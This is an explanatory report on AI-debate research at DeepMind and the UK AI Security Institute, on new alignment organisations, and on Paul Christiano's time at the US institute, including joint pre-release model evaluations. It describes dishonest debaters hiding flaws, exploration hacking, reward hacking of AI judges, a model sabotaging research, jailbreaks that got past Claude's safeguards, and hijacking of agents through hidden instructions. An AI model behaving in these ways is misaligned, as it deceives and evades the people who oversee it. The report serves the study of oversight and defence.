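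The change made sense for the institute, which had few people who could advise on so many subjects. It also meant that, by the end, only about a fifth of Irving's technical advice was on alignment, although he had led an alignment team at DeepMind.

While he was chief scientist, Irving gave an interview to The Cognitive Revolution, published as *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*. According to the host's summary, he doubted that current safety techniques would prove highly reliable and warned that they might all fail at once for the same basic reasons. Combining several imperfect methods gives less protection if they tend to fail together. Two safeguards that each fail 1% of the time will both fail in only 1 of 10,000 cases if their failures are independent, but in 1 of 100 if they always fail together, which is no better than using one safeguard.

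The clearest evidence that the institute's technical judgement reaches the top of government dates from after Irving's departure. On 29 November 2026 the institute wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, who read parts of the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day. The MP Liam Byrne's transcript, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), records the institute's view that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though the institute was highly uncertain about this. Burnham said the institute was one of the influences on his decision to speak out. He proposed four principles for an international agreement, including checks on developers by independent experts.

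The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes another passage from the letter, according to which "there is no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques "will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". This closely resembles the first step of Irving's argument in 2024. He had planned to stay on as an adviser and may have contributed to the letter, but by 2026 many people in the field would have written the same thing.

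### Who leads the research now

The institute does not appear to have named a new chief scientist. Chris Summerfield, who studies AI's effects on society, was the only research director besides Irving listed as leadership on AISI's *About* page in mid-2026.

Almost all of the institute's other top leadership has also changed. The founding director, Oliver Ilott, took a more senior job in the department in 2025. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that his replacement was Adam Beaumont, former chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and that the appointment seemed to confirm the institute's focus on national security. By then, Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had taken on a second role as the Prime Minister's AI adviser.

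Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026. According to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, the new director was Henry de Zoete, a technology founder and government adviser who had helped set up the institute, and the chief strategy officer was Nate Burnikell, who had spent a decade in government departments. Both signed the November letter to Burnham as the institute's directors. Ilott went on to lead a new AI Taskforce in the Office for Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

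At the end of September, Leung gave up both her full-time jobs for personal reasons. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she would continue to advise the government as vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the new taskforce. The institute therefore lost its chief scientist and its full-time chief technology officer within a few months of each other.

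The institute still had more than 100 technical employees to carry on the work in October 2026, but senior researchers were harder to find. In his farewell essay, Irving had invited experienced people to come and do his job, and in October the institute was still asking for expressions of interest from possible research directors in its *Current openings at AI Security Institute*.

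## Research on debate after Irving left DeepMind

Debate was the research agenda most closely tied to Irving when he left DeepMind, and he had published a new paper on it weeks before he agreed to leave. DeepMind continued to run debate experiments after he left. Irving returned to the theory at the UK institute with former DeepMind colleagues, and university researchers have since corrected and improved on their results.

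### How debate works

Irving first proposed debate while he was at OpenAI. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes it as a game between two AI systems. Both answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a set limit. A human judge decides which system gave the most true, useful information. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense. After training, the system can answer questions without debating.

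The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, honesty is the best strategy, because the opponent can easily win by refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treated the claim as an empirical question whose answer might vary between settings.

Their everyday example is a choice of holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express passport service takes only two weeks. The judge then only has to check how long that service takes, rather than compare beaches or climates. A debate follows a single path through all the possible arguments, but that path is informative because each side looks for the other's weakest point.

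The theoretical case for debate is an analogy with complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. On its own, H can answer the questions in the class P. If an AI system gives H a solution x to check, H can also answer those in NP, the questions whose "yes" answers are easy to verify given the right evidence. If a second system can reply with y, the first wins only if it has an x that H accepts against every possible y, or ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1, where q is the question. Each further statement adds another ∃ or ∀. If the number of statements can also grow polynomially, debate with perfect play can answer every question in PSPACE, the class of problems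 that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP.

Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a large question. There are six primes up to 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice says there are seven. The rules make her split the range in half and give a count for each part, so she says there are four up to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob knows the second count is wrong and picks it. Alice then has to split that range too, and says there is one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob picks 13 to 16. She says there is one prime in 13 to 14 and another in 15 to 16. Bob picks the last pair, and Alice has to name a prime in it. She says 15, which the judge can reject by dividing it by 3.

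The judge has done a few additions and tested one number. Because each round halves the range, a debate about the primes up to a billion would take about 30 rounds.

The 2018 paper also included a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two agents argued over which digit an image showed by revealing one pixel at a time to a simple classifier that could see nothing else. The classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The agents could choose misleading pixels but could not fake them, which gave honesty a big advantage that it lacks in most verbal arguments.

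### Obfuscated arguments

In the prime-counting game, Bob has to know the true count for every range. Counting is easy up to 16, but for enormous numbers it could take any real computer too long. The 2018 theory avoided this problem by giving both debaters unlimited computing power.

In 2020 the researcher Beth Barnes described a way debate can fail, known as the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into many subclaims, only one of which is false, so that neither side can work out which one it is. Both debaters may know that the argument has a flaw, but the honest one cannot point to it and so loses. The problem came up in experiments before anyone had a theory of it, so AI systems might well learn the same trick in training.

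For example, let x be the product of two very large secret primes, and suppose Alice claims that x is prime. A fast test shows both debaters that she is wrong, but it does not reveal the factors. Alice divides the numbers between 1 and x into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. To identify a false subclaim, Bob would have to find a factor of x, and the widely used RSA encryption system is secure only because nobody knows how to do that efficiently.

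Irving was working on this problem just before he left DeepMind. On 27 November 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, which gave protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest side that uses exponentially many. But the protocols require a debater to write out the whole argument in steps that a human could check. For a large program, that means documenting how and why every part of the code works. In earlier versions of debate, debaters had to spell out only the part in dispute, which was much of the appeal.

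### DeepMind's experiments

In July 2024, DeepMind published its first large study of debate since Irving's departure. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* tested whether debates between strong language models help weaker models judge correctly. Zachary Kenton and Noah Siegel were joint first authors, and Rohin Shah was the last author. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving's coauthor on debate theory, was also an author, but Irving was not. The debaters ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, so most of the experiments probably took place after Irving had agreed to leave.

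The team used nine tasks, with 128 questions from each, and made about five million calls to the models. In some tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see. In others, which tested mathematics, coding, logic or image understanding, the debaters and the judge had the same information. The judges were four models of different strengths. The team compared debate with letting the judge answer alone and with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for a single answer and the judge questions it.

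Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task. The team acknowledged that consultancy was a weak baseline, because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters had an article that the judge lacked. On text questions without such an article, debate made GPT-3.5 slightly more accurate as a judge, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate. Extra rounds of debate made no difference.

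Results were more encouraging when a debater or consultant could choose which answer to defend. When it chose the wrong answer, judges were much better at noticing in a debate than in a consultation. But none of these models had been trained on debate, and the theory predicts honesty only from systems that have been. Kenton and colleagues called this training the most immediate next step.

DeepMind published that step two years later in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), which used debate to train a model on competition-style mathematics problems. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model learns from another model's judgments. Its main weakness is reward hacking, where the model in training learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of getting better at the task.

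In the experiment, Alice wrote a solution and Bob wrote a critique of it. A weaker model then voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was right. If six votes were in Alice's favor, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. One model played both roles and learned from both, while the judge stayed the same. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

Without Bob, Alice soon learned to fool the judge, and her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. The judge stayed reliable for much longer when Bob took part. Alice's accuracy then peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more because a developer who lacks the correct answers cannot tell when to stop training.

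Debate worked only after the researchers limited the length of Bob's critiques. In early runs the critiques kept getting longer, and Bob won almost every time because the judge favoured long answers. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this, but it could also stop Bob from explaining a complicated mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to hacking the judge by default.

DeepMind was therefore able to continue its experimental work on debate, with Kenton as first author and Shah as last author on both papers. Irving might have run the training experiment sooner, but the two-year gap is weak evidence that his departure delayed it, because the experiment needed a capable model that could still improve and a weaker judge that was still useful.

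### Debate at the UK institute

Irving wrote about debate in a forum post on 20 June 2024, two months after he started at the institute. His next posts were about other subjects, including control and automating alignment research. He returned to debate on 8 May 2025, the day after the institute's Alignment Team published its research agenda, and posted four pieces on debate or related supervision problems in seven weeks. The gap of more than ten months may be due to the time he spent on safety cases and advising officials, though theoretical work can also take that long to write up.

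The post of 8 May introduced *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, in which Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) imagined an AI company that uses a slightly superhuman model to do AI research. The worry is that the model might sabotage this research, for instance by inventing results. One copy of the model would discuss ideas with the company's staff but could not run code. Another would run experiments in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, complete work that would take a person one or two weeks, and send back a report. The company would then reset the data centre.

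The company would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has made the model about as good at debate as it can get.
2. A model that good at debate is honest in all but a small share of its answers.
3. Continued training during use keeps the share of dishonest answers low.
4. The company can tolerate that many dishonest answers without serious harm.

The first claim could fail if a model deliberately avoids trying strategies that training would reward, which researchers call exploration hacking. For instance, it might never use a good counterargument, to hide it from its developers. Buhl and colleagues had some early ideas for detecting exploration hacking but no reliable method. The second claim needs human judgments that are right often enough and a form of debate that defeats obfuscated arguments. To defeat such arguments, they relied on a protocol they had not yet published. They did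 not think anyone could make a strong argument from the sketch at the time.

The sketch was the first detailed safety case for alignment, and the first whose main evidence was a theory of training instead of test results. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticizes alignment researchers for mostly using safety cases to justify finished systems, not to reduce hazards throughout a system's life as other industries do. This criticism of the field is fair, but it applies less to the debate sketch, which starts with how to train the model and served mainly to identify missing research.

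### Prover-estimator debate

The missing protocol appeared in June 2025. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed Bob's job. He no longer has to find the flaw in Alice's argument, only to estimate how likely each part of it is to be true. The protocol works as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, says whether a claim is true. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that it is. Alice gets a small starting reward that grows with how far Bob's estimate agrees with her.
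2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into a few subclaims that would settle it.
3. Bob gives a probability for each possible combination of true and false subclaims. Together these imply a new probability for the original claim.
4. If the new probability differs from Bob's earlier one in the direction Alice predicted, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it moved the other way, she loses.
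5. Alice picks a subclaim that she thinks Bob has misjudged, and they repeat the process with that subclaim for higher stakes.
6. In the last round, a human judges the small claim that remains, and the reward depends on how far Bob's probability was from the human's answer.

Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with ten subclaims, all of which must hold, and neither side can tell which one is false. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be it. He then gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and the conclusion a 0% chance. Alice has to pick a subclaim whose probability he has misjudged. She will probably pick a true one, for which 90% is only ten percentage points too low, so she gains very little.

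The main theorem has two parts. First, if Alice is honest, knows the answers to her subclaims and makes a stable argument, her expected reward is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ whatever Bob does, where d is the depth of the argument and ρ measures how sensitive it is to errors. Second, whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob has one that keeps her average reward to at most her share of correct answers times 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, plus a small error. An Alice who is right 60% of the time can therefore get only about 60% of the reward an honest Alice is guaranteed. A developer could use Alice's average reward to check whether training had worked.

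Bob's strategy needs more computation than Alice's, but not too much more as long as she uses few subclaims at each step. The theorem's bound on Bob's work includes a factor of 2³ᑫ for q subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

The important assumption is stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. Suppose the conclusion is that most studies of a drug find that it works. If two-thirds of them do, at least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion, so ρ is about 4. But if only 50 of 99 studies are favourable, a single error overturns it, and ρ is 50.

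An honest Alice can lose if every argument she has is unstable. A long mathematical proof, for example, is unstable because one mistake ruins the conclusion. The restriction makes debate less useful but not less safe, since Bob can still defeat false arguments that are unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that people should distrust any argument that depends on many uncertain judgments all being right. This is reasonable for evidence about a drug, but it is unclear how many of the questions developers care about have stable arguments.

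### Corrections and improvements

The main theorem in the first preprint was wrong because of a mistake in the definition of stability. Three university researchers, Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, found and fixed the error and are now coauthors. The corrected version is dated 23 July 2026, more than a year after the original.

The same three researchers then worked with Brown-Cohen, but without Irving, on a better protocol. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice states an answer to each of her subclaims. Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses, or pick a subclaim at random to examine.

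In the drug example, Alice says that two-thirds of the studies are favourable. If most are not, she must have lied about at least a quarter of those she counted as favourable, so picking one of those at random has at least a one in four chance of exposing a lie. In general, the chance is at least 1/ρ at each level, so the number of debates needed grows with ρᵈ, while checking everything takes qᵈ steps. With 99 subclaims at each of three levels and ρ = 4, debate takes roughly 64 rounds, multiplied by a modest factor for confidence, while checking everything takes 970,299 steps.

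The new protocol handles the same problems as prover-estimator debate but ensures honesty on each question, rather than only on average over many questions. Bob also no longer needs a different reply to each strategy that Alice might adopt, which should make training more stable. All the theoretical work so far has treated human judgment as a black box. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that does this can do much better than the new one, so further progress will need assumptions about how people judge.

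Irving's last debate paper from the institute, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), measures the judge's work by how many bits of the question and the debate the judge has to read. If a circuit of s logic gates can compute the answer, log₂(s) + 3 bits are enough, or about 23 for a million gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, Bob points to one that is wrong, and the judge checks only that gate. The result again assumes all-powerful debaters, so it does not help with obfuscated arguments.

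In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether real people judge debates well, which none of these theorems can show. They collected 507 human judgments on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, and arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single AI consultant did not help. Judges had only two answers to choose from, though, so 57.6% is still not much better than guessing.

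The results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. AI judges matter because developers would probably use them for most debates in training, as DeepMind did, since human time is expensive. Carro and colleagues also tested a suggestion by Irving and the institute to use several judges. Weighting human judges' votes by confidence raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but adding more AI judges didn't significantly help.

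Two more papers from late 2026 show that research on debate has spread to Canada and Australia. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* came out of Canadian academic research, and the UK's research agency ARIA supported one of the researchers. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* was a collaboration with Australia's AI Safety Institute.

Brown-Cohen is the main link between DeepMind's work and the institute's. He is an author of the 2023 paper, both of DeepMind's experimental papers, both theory papers with the institute, and the October 2026 protocol. Irving's move probably slowed the research less because Brown-Cohen was at DeepMind and knew the theory well.

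### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Team also paid for research outside the institute. It opened the Alignment Project to applicants on 30 July 2025, with a deadline six weeks later, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply*. The fund began with £15 million. For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest philanthropic funder, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year.

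More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The team shortlisted 101 of them and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. In February 2026 the institute announced the first 60 grants, which went to projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

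By then the fund had grown to £27 million, an average of about £450,000 per project. Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and some came with computing time. The backers included the Canadian and Australian safety institutes, charities, and several companies whose models the institute tests or might test. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* said that the company's money would not influence the choice of projects and that some useful research doesn't fit any one company's plans.

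The grants funded alignment work by people who had mostly worked in other fields. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are using the theory of incentives to study how to control AI systems, including by choosing what a system remembers. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. LawZero, the nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Bengio also sits on the project's advisory board.

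It is too early to judge the results. By September 2026, Bergemann and Morris had written a paper with Andrew Koh on incentives and AI control. The fund also helped pay for *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), on a method meant to instil good behaviour between a model's initial training and its final tuning. Most of the other projects had been running for less than a year.

In February the UK AI Security Institute promised that a second round would open in the summer, but it did not. By August, the institute's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason. The team that ran the fund was losing people at the time, which is a likely explanation, but the money may also have run out.

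### From Sequent to Resolution

Irving left the institute with two colleagues from its Alignment Team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau. The three founded Sequent with four people from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks change as they learn. More researchers from both groups joined them. Two weeks after the launch, they found that a friend's start-up was already called Sequent, so they renamed their organisation Resolution.

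Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, soon gave Resolution a $160 million grant. Of this, $108 million is certain, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the organisation needs. The process took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. The certain part alone is about three times the size of the whole Alignment Project and nine times Transformer's estimate of what Open Philanthropy spent in this area in 2024, though it will probably have to last several years.

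Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, with a large office in Berkeley and other researchers working remotely. Besides debate, the programme covers learning theory, game theory and the kind of mechanistic explanation that Christiano's Alignment Research Center works on. The founders want the groups in these areas to fill gaps in each other's work. For instance, learning theory might show whether practical training can reach the honest strategies that debate theory describes.

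The founders chose not to join an AI company, even though that would have given them easier access to models. One reason is that they expect it to be easier to warn the public from outside a company if they find that alignment is very hard.

Resolution may be the institute's largest contribution to alignment research, even though it is no longer part of the institute. The founders say the collaboration between the Alignment Team and Timaeus was one of the main reasons they joined forces. Irving and Pfau also had published work on debate from their time in government, which must have made it easier to raise money. But Irving was already well known in 2024 and might have been able to found something similar then, with less money available.

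### What the institute kept

At least three members of the institute's alignment leadership and research staff left for Resolution, including two of the four people who wrote the debate safety case. The institute kept its grant projects and had offered grant holders advice from the Alignment Team throughout their projects, but some of the people best placed to give that advice now work elsewhere. Resolution has a small budget for outside grants but does not plan to recruit researchers who still need a lot of mentoring.

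The institute still does alignment research of a more practical kind. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, November 2026) examined Mythos 5's part in the July incident during the institute's cyber tests. The six researchers, who all work at the institute and include Xander Davies from its red team, also wanted to learn what the incident revealed about alignment failures in other models.

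This work suits a government institute, which can test unreleased models from several companies and has its own records of what went wrong. The work is also much closer to evaluation than to the theory of debate, which researchers now study mainly at DeepMind, Resolution and universities.

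## Paul Christiano at the US AI Safety Institute, 2024 to 2026

Paul Christiano, who worked with Irving on the 2018 debate proposal, entered government in the same month as Irving. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced his appointment as Head of AI Safety at the US institute on 16 April 2024. His job was evaluation, with a focus on national security. His NIST staff page, *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024), does not list alignment research among his duties.

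Christiano has since described himself as the institute's former technical lead, both before and after its renaming in June 2025. He is now a part-time adviser there. He probably became an adviser before he returned to running ARC in 2026, because his MATS profile lists him as an adviser but still describes ARC as a place he used to run.

### Reported opposition at NIST

News of the appointment leaked almost six weeks early. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that staff and scientists at NIST had threatened to resign over it. They reportedly feared that Christiano's ties to effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism is a related view that gives priority to the long-term future. One source also said that officials had rushed him through the hiring process.

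The evidence for a revolt was thin. VentureBeat cited "at least two" anonymous sources with direct knowledge, but did not say whether they worked at NIST or how many people had threatened to leave. No resignation over the appointment seems to have become public.

The reported worry is plausible, though, because NIST depends on a reputation for neutrality and Christiano was known for his views on catastrophe. When the government confirmed the appointment, SiliconANGLE (2024) singled him out from the new team as a reputed former "AI doomer" and quoted a 2023 podcast in which he spoke of a "50/50 chance" of doom.

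Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, defended Christiano in the VentureBeat story, calling him "extremely qualified" for the tasks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks that President Biden's executive order on AI had given NIST. But Kaushik also sympathised with the scientists. He said that testing general-purpose models for hypothetical risks was new, and that he hoped Raimondo would reconsider the appointment if it was going to make NIST lose its best people.

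Christiano is a computer scientist, not an expert on weapons or disease. The case for appointing him was that he knew how to test AI models, having started the project that became METR. The institute could borrow other expertise. By the end of 2024, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were helping with its cyber tests, and others from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security were helping with biology.

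### Whether a standards agency was the right host

After the appointment, people who work on AI safety argued online about a different worry, whether NIST was a good place for open-ended research. NIST mostly writes standards for established sciences, where experts agree on what to measure and how. Experts don't agree on this for the risks of advanced AI, so critics thought a cautious standards agency would be a poor fit.

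One answer was that Christiano had not taken the post to do alignment research. The critics replied that he would still need to do some research, because good tests for dangerous abilities did not exist yet. METR was still working out how to build them. Part of the disagreement was only over whether to call METR's work alignment research, and the critics' point holds either way.

Defenders of NIST also suggested that groups like METR could invent tests and a public agency could turn the best ones into explicit standards. A sceptic doubted that anyone could do this well yet, arguing that units such as the metre are useful because they reflect laws of nature, and that nobody has found comparable laws for AI. The sceptic cited biosafety levels as a warning. These set precautions for laboratories that handle pathogens, but serious accidents have continued for decades in laboratories trying to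 follow them. Someone with experience in biosecurity disagreed, saying that the precautions are sound and that the problem is patchy oversight.

It was also unclear which agency would have been better. Some people suggested the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, partly because the Commerce Department rarely handles this kind of national security work. But Biden's order had already given the task to NIST, and creating a new agency would have taken time.

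### The positions he gave up

US law makes it a crime for federal officials to take a substantial part in a matter that affects the finances of an organisation they serve as a director, trustee or employee, unless they have a waiver. Without one, they can give up the outside position or recuse themselves from the matter. Recusal would have made little sense for Christiano in 2024, because his job was to test the leading companies' models and he was a trustee at one of those companies.

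Christiano was one of the first five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company but choose some of its directors. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, they would choose a majority of the board within four years. They could use this power to give the company's leaders a reason to check future models carefully for catastrophic risks, even if that meant not being first to market.

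Christiano resigned from the Trust in April 2024 to take the government post. Anthropic's notice of his resignation appears in the comments on Stein-Perlman's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024). Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, had left the previous December, also to avoid possible conflicts of interest. A commenter on the same post described the two men as the Trust's AI safety experts and said that neither had been replaced by 31 May. The other three trustees all ran charities. By mid-2026 only one of those three, Neil Buddy Shah, remained, and the other trustees were Richard Fontaine and the economist Ben Bernanke. Another commenter thought the Trust was still short of alignment expertise.

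The size of this loss depends on how much power the Trust had. Stein-Perlman argued that it might have very little, because Anthropic's stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it. Anthropic confirms that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. But the company expected its board to benefit from the trustees' expertise, and a trustee who understands alignment can give useful advice even if the Trust has little power.

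Christiano also left METR, where he had been a technical adviser and a board member. METR says he is no longer affiliated but gives no date or reason. His government post is a likely reason, because METR tests models from some of the same companies as the institute.

Senior people in a small field often advise several organisations at once, and taking a government post can end most of those roles within weeks. The organisations then have to look for replacements among the few people with similar experience, many of whom have conflicts of interest themselves.

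In 2026 Christiano faced a similar conflict when he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI, and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. This time he kept his advisory post at the US centre, where he works one day a week as a special government employee, a category for people who serve no more than 130 days a year. But the OpenAI Foundation says he will recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

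He now advises OpenAI on safety and can no longer work on model evaluations for the government, which were the main duty of his original post. He can presumably still advise the centre on broader questions, such as guidance for developers.

### Agreements with developers

The US institute had no power to demand unreleased models, so it needed the companies' consent. In August 2024 it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to ANSI's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024), the agreements provided for access to major new models before and after release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks.

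Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, probably deserves most of the credit for the agreements. Digital Watch's *US AI Safety Institute director steps down amid uncertainty* says she oversaw them. Christiano had worked at one of the companies and been a trustee of the other, which may have helped, but there is no public evidence that it did.

### The joint tests of 2024

The institute's most detailed early results come from two joint evaluations with its British counterpart. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* summarises the first. Anthropic released that model on 22 October 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* gives the results of the second, and OpenAI released o1 that December. Each institute ran its own tests, and both shared their findings with the company before release.

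US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe the method in their technical report on Claude. Staff first ran practice tasks and read through the results for problems that might hide what the model could do. They then adjusted the prompts and the test environment and ran the full set of tasks.

In many of the tests the model acted as an agent. The testing software sent it a task, a list of tools and a record of everything it had done so far. The model reasoned in writing and then proposed an action, such as running a program or editing a file. The software carried out the action on an isolated virtual computer, added the result to the record and prompted the model for the next step. The cycle repeated until the model finished the task or ran out of steps.

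The table compares each model's score with the best score among the other models in the same exercise. For the machine learning test, 0% means the agent did not improve a small AI model, and 100% means it matched the best improvement made by people.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best other model, Claude exercise | OpenAI o1 | Best other model, o1 exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public cyber challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
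| Apprentice-level cyber tasks (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving a machine learning model (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Neither model was far ahead of those already on the market. The main exception was cryptography, where o1 solved three challenges that no other model could.

Small differences in the table mean little. In the US cyber test, 32.5% is 13 challenges out of 40 and 35% is 14. The two institutes measured uncertainty with the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the task scores divided by the square root of the number of tasks. If each challenge counts as either solved or unsolved, the standard error for Claude is √(0.325 × 0.675 / 40), or about 7 percentage points, well above the 2.5-point difference that one challenge makes.

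The scores also depended on how the testers ran the models. The o1 exercise used four other models for comparison, all of which had been in the Claude exercise a few weeks earlier. None of the four scored above 36% on the British apprentice-level tasks in the Claude exercise, but one scored 46% in the o1 exercise. The testers had most likely improved the software around the models, though chance or a small change in one of the models could have contributed. The American machine learning scores fell. Claude scored 57% in its own exercise, but no comparison model scored above 49% in the o1 exercise.

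The version of o1 that the institutes received also had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. The testers rewrote prompts and added simple ways for it to recover from errors, but warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher. These problems support the critics who said that AI testing was not yet a mature science. The institutes were open about the limits of their work, calling their findings preliminary and saying that nobody should read them as a judgement on whether a model was safe to release.

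For biology, the US institute used LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Without tools, Claude did significantly worse than human experts on every type of question tested except those about reading tables. When the testers gave it bioinformatics software, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Testing the model only without tools would therefore have underestimated what a determined user could do with it. The UK institute did not publish its biology results.

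Both institutes also tried to get Claude to answer harmful requests. The US team used publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, and most of them worked. The UK team used both public and private jailbreaks and also routinely got past the safeguards. The o1 exercise did not include a safeguards test.

In its published work on both models, the US team relied on public collections of tasks, while 32 of the UK team's 47 cyber challenges were private. Public tests suit a standards agency because anyone can repeat them, but a model may have seen the questions in training. The US institute may also have chosen public tests because it was new and had little money.

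None of the published tests measured whether a model would deceive its developers or try to escape their control, both central questions in Christiano's earlier research. The test of whether models could improve other models came closest, because an AI system that can do AI research could speed up progress beyond what people can supervise.

The US, UK and Singapore institutes also ran a smaller trial in October and November 2024, using Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. NIST says the institutes used three public benchmarks, including one in fourteen languages. They knew the other two were probably too easy for current models, but they wanted to learn how to run tests together.

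### Guidance and later evaluations

In July 2024 the US institute published draft guidance for developers on managing the risk that people will misuse their models, followed by a second draft in January 2025. The institute advised companies to predict likely kinds of misuse, protect models from theft, measure the risk before release and watch for misuse afterwards.

That January the institute also published an experiment on hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email. The institute tested agents running on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. After a joint exercise with attackers from the UK institute, the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. Testing only the known attacks would have made the agents seem much safer than they were.

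After the institute became CAISI, it turned to Chinese models, and in September 2025 it published an evaluation of several made by DeepSeek. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those running on leading American models to follow an attacker's instructions. With a common jailbreak, the same model complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The results suited an administration that wanted to show an American lead, but the weaknesses were real and mattered to anyone using the models.

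### What Christiano contributed

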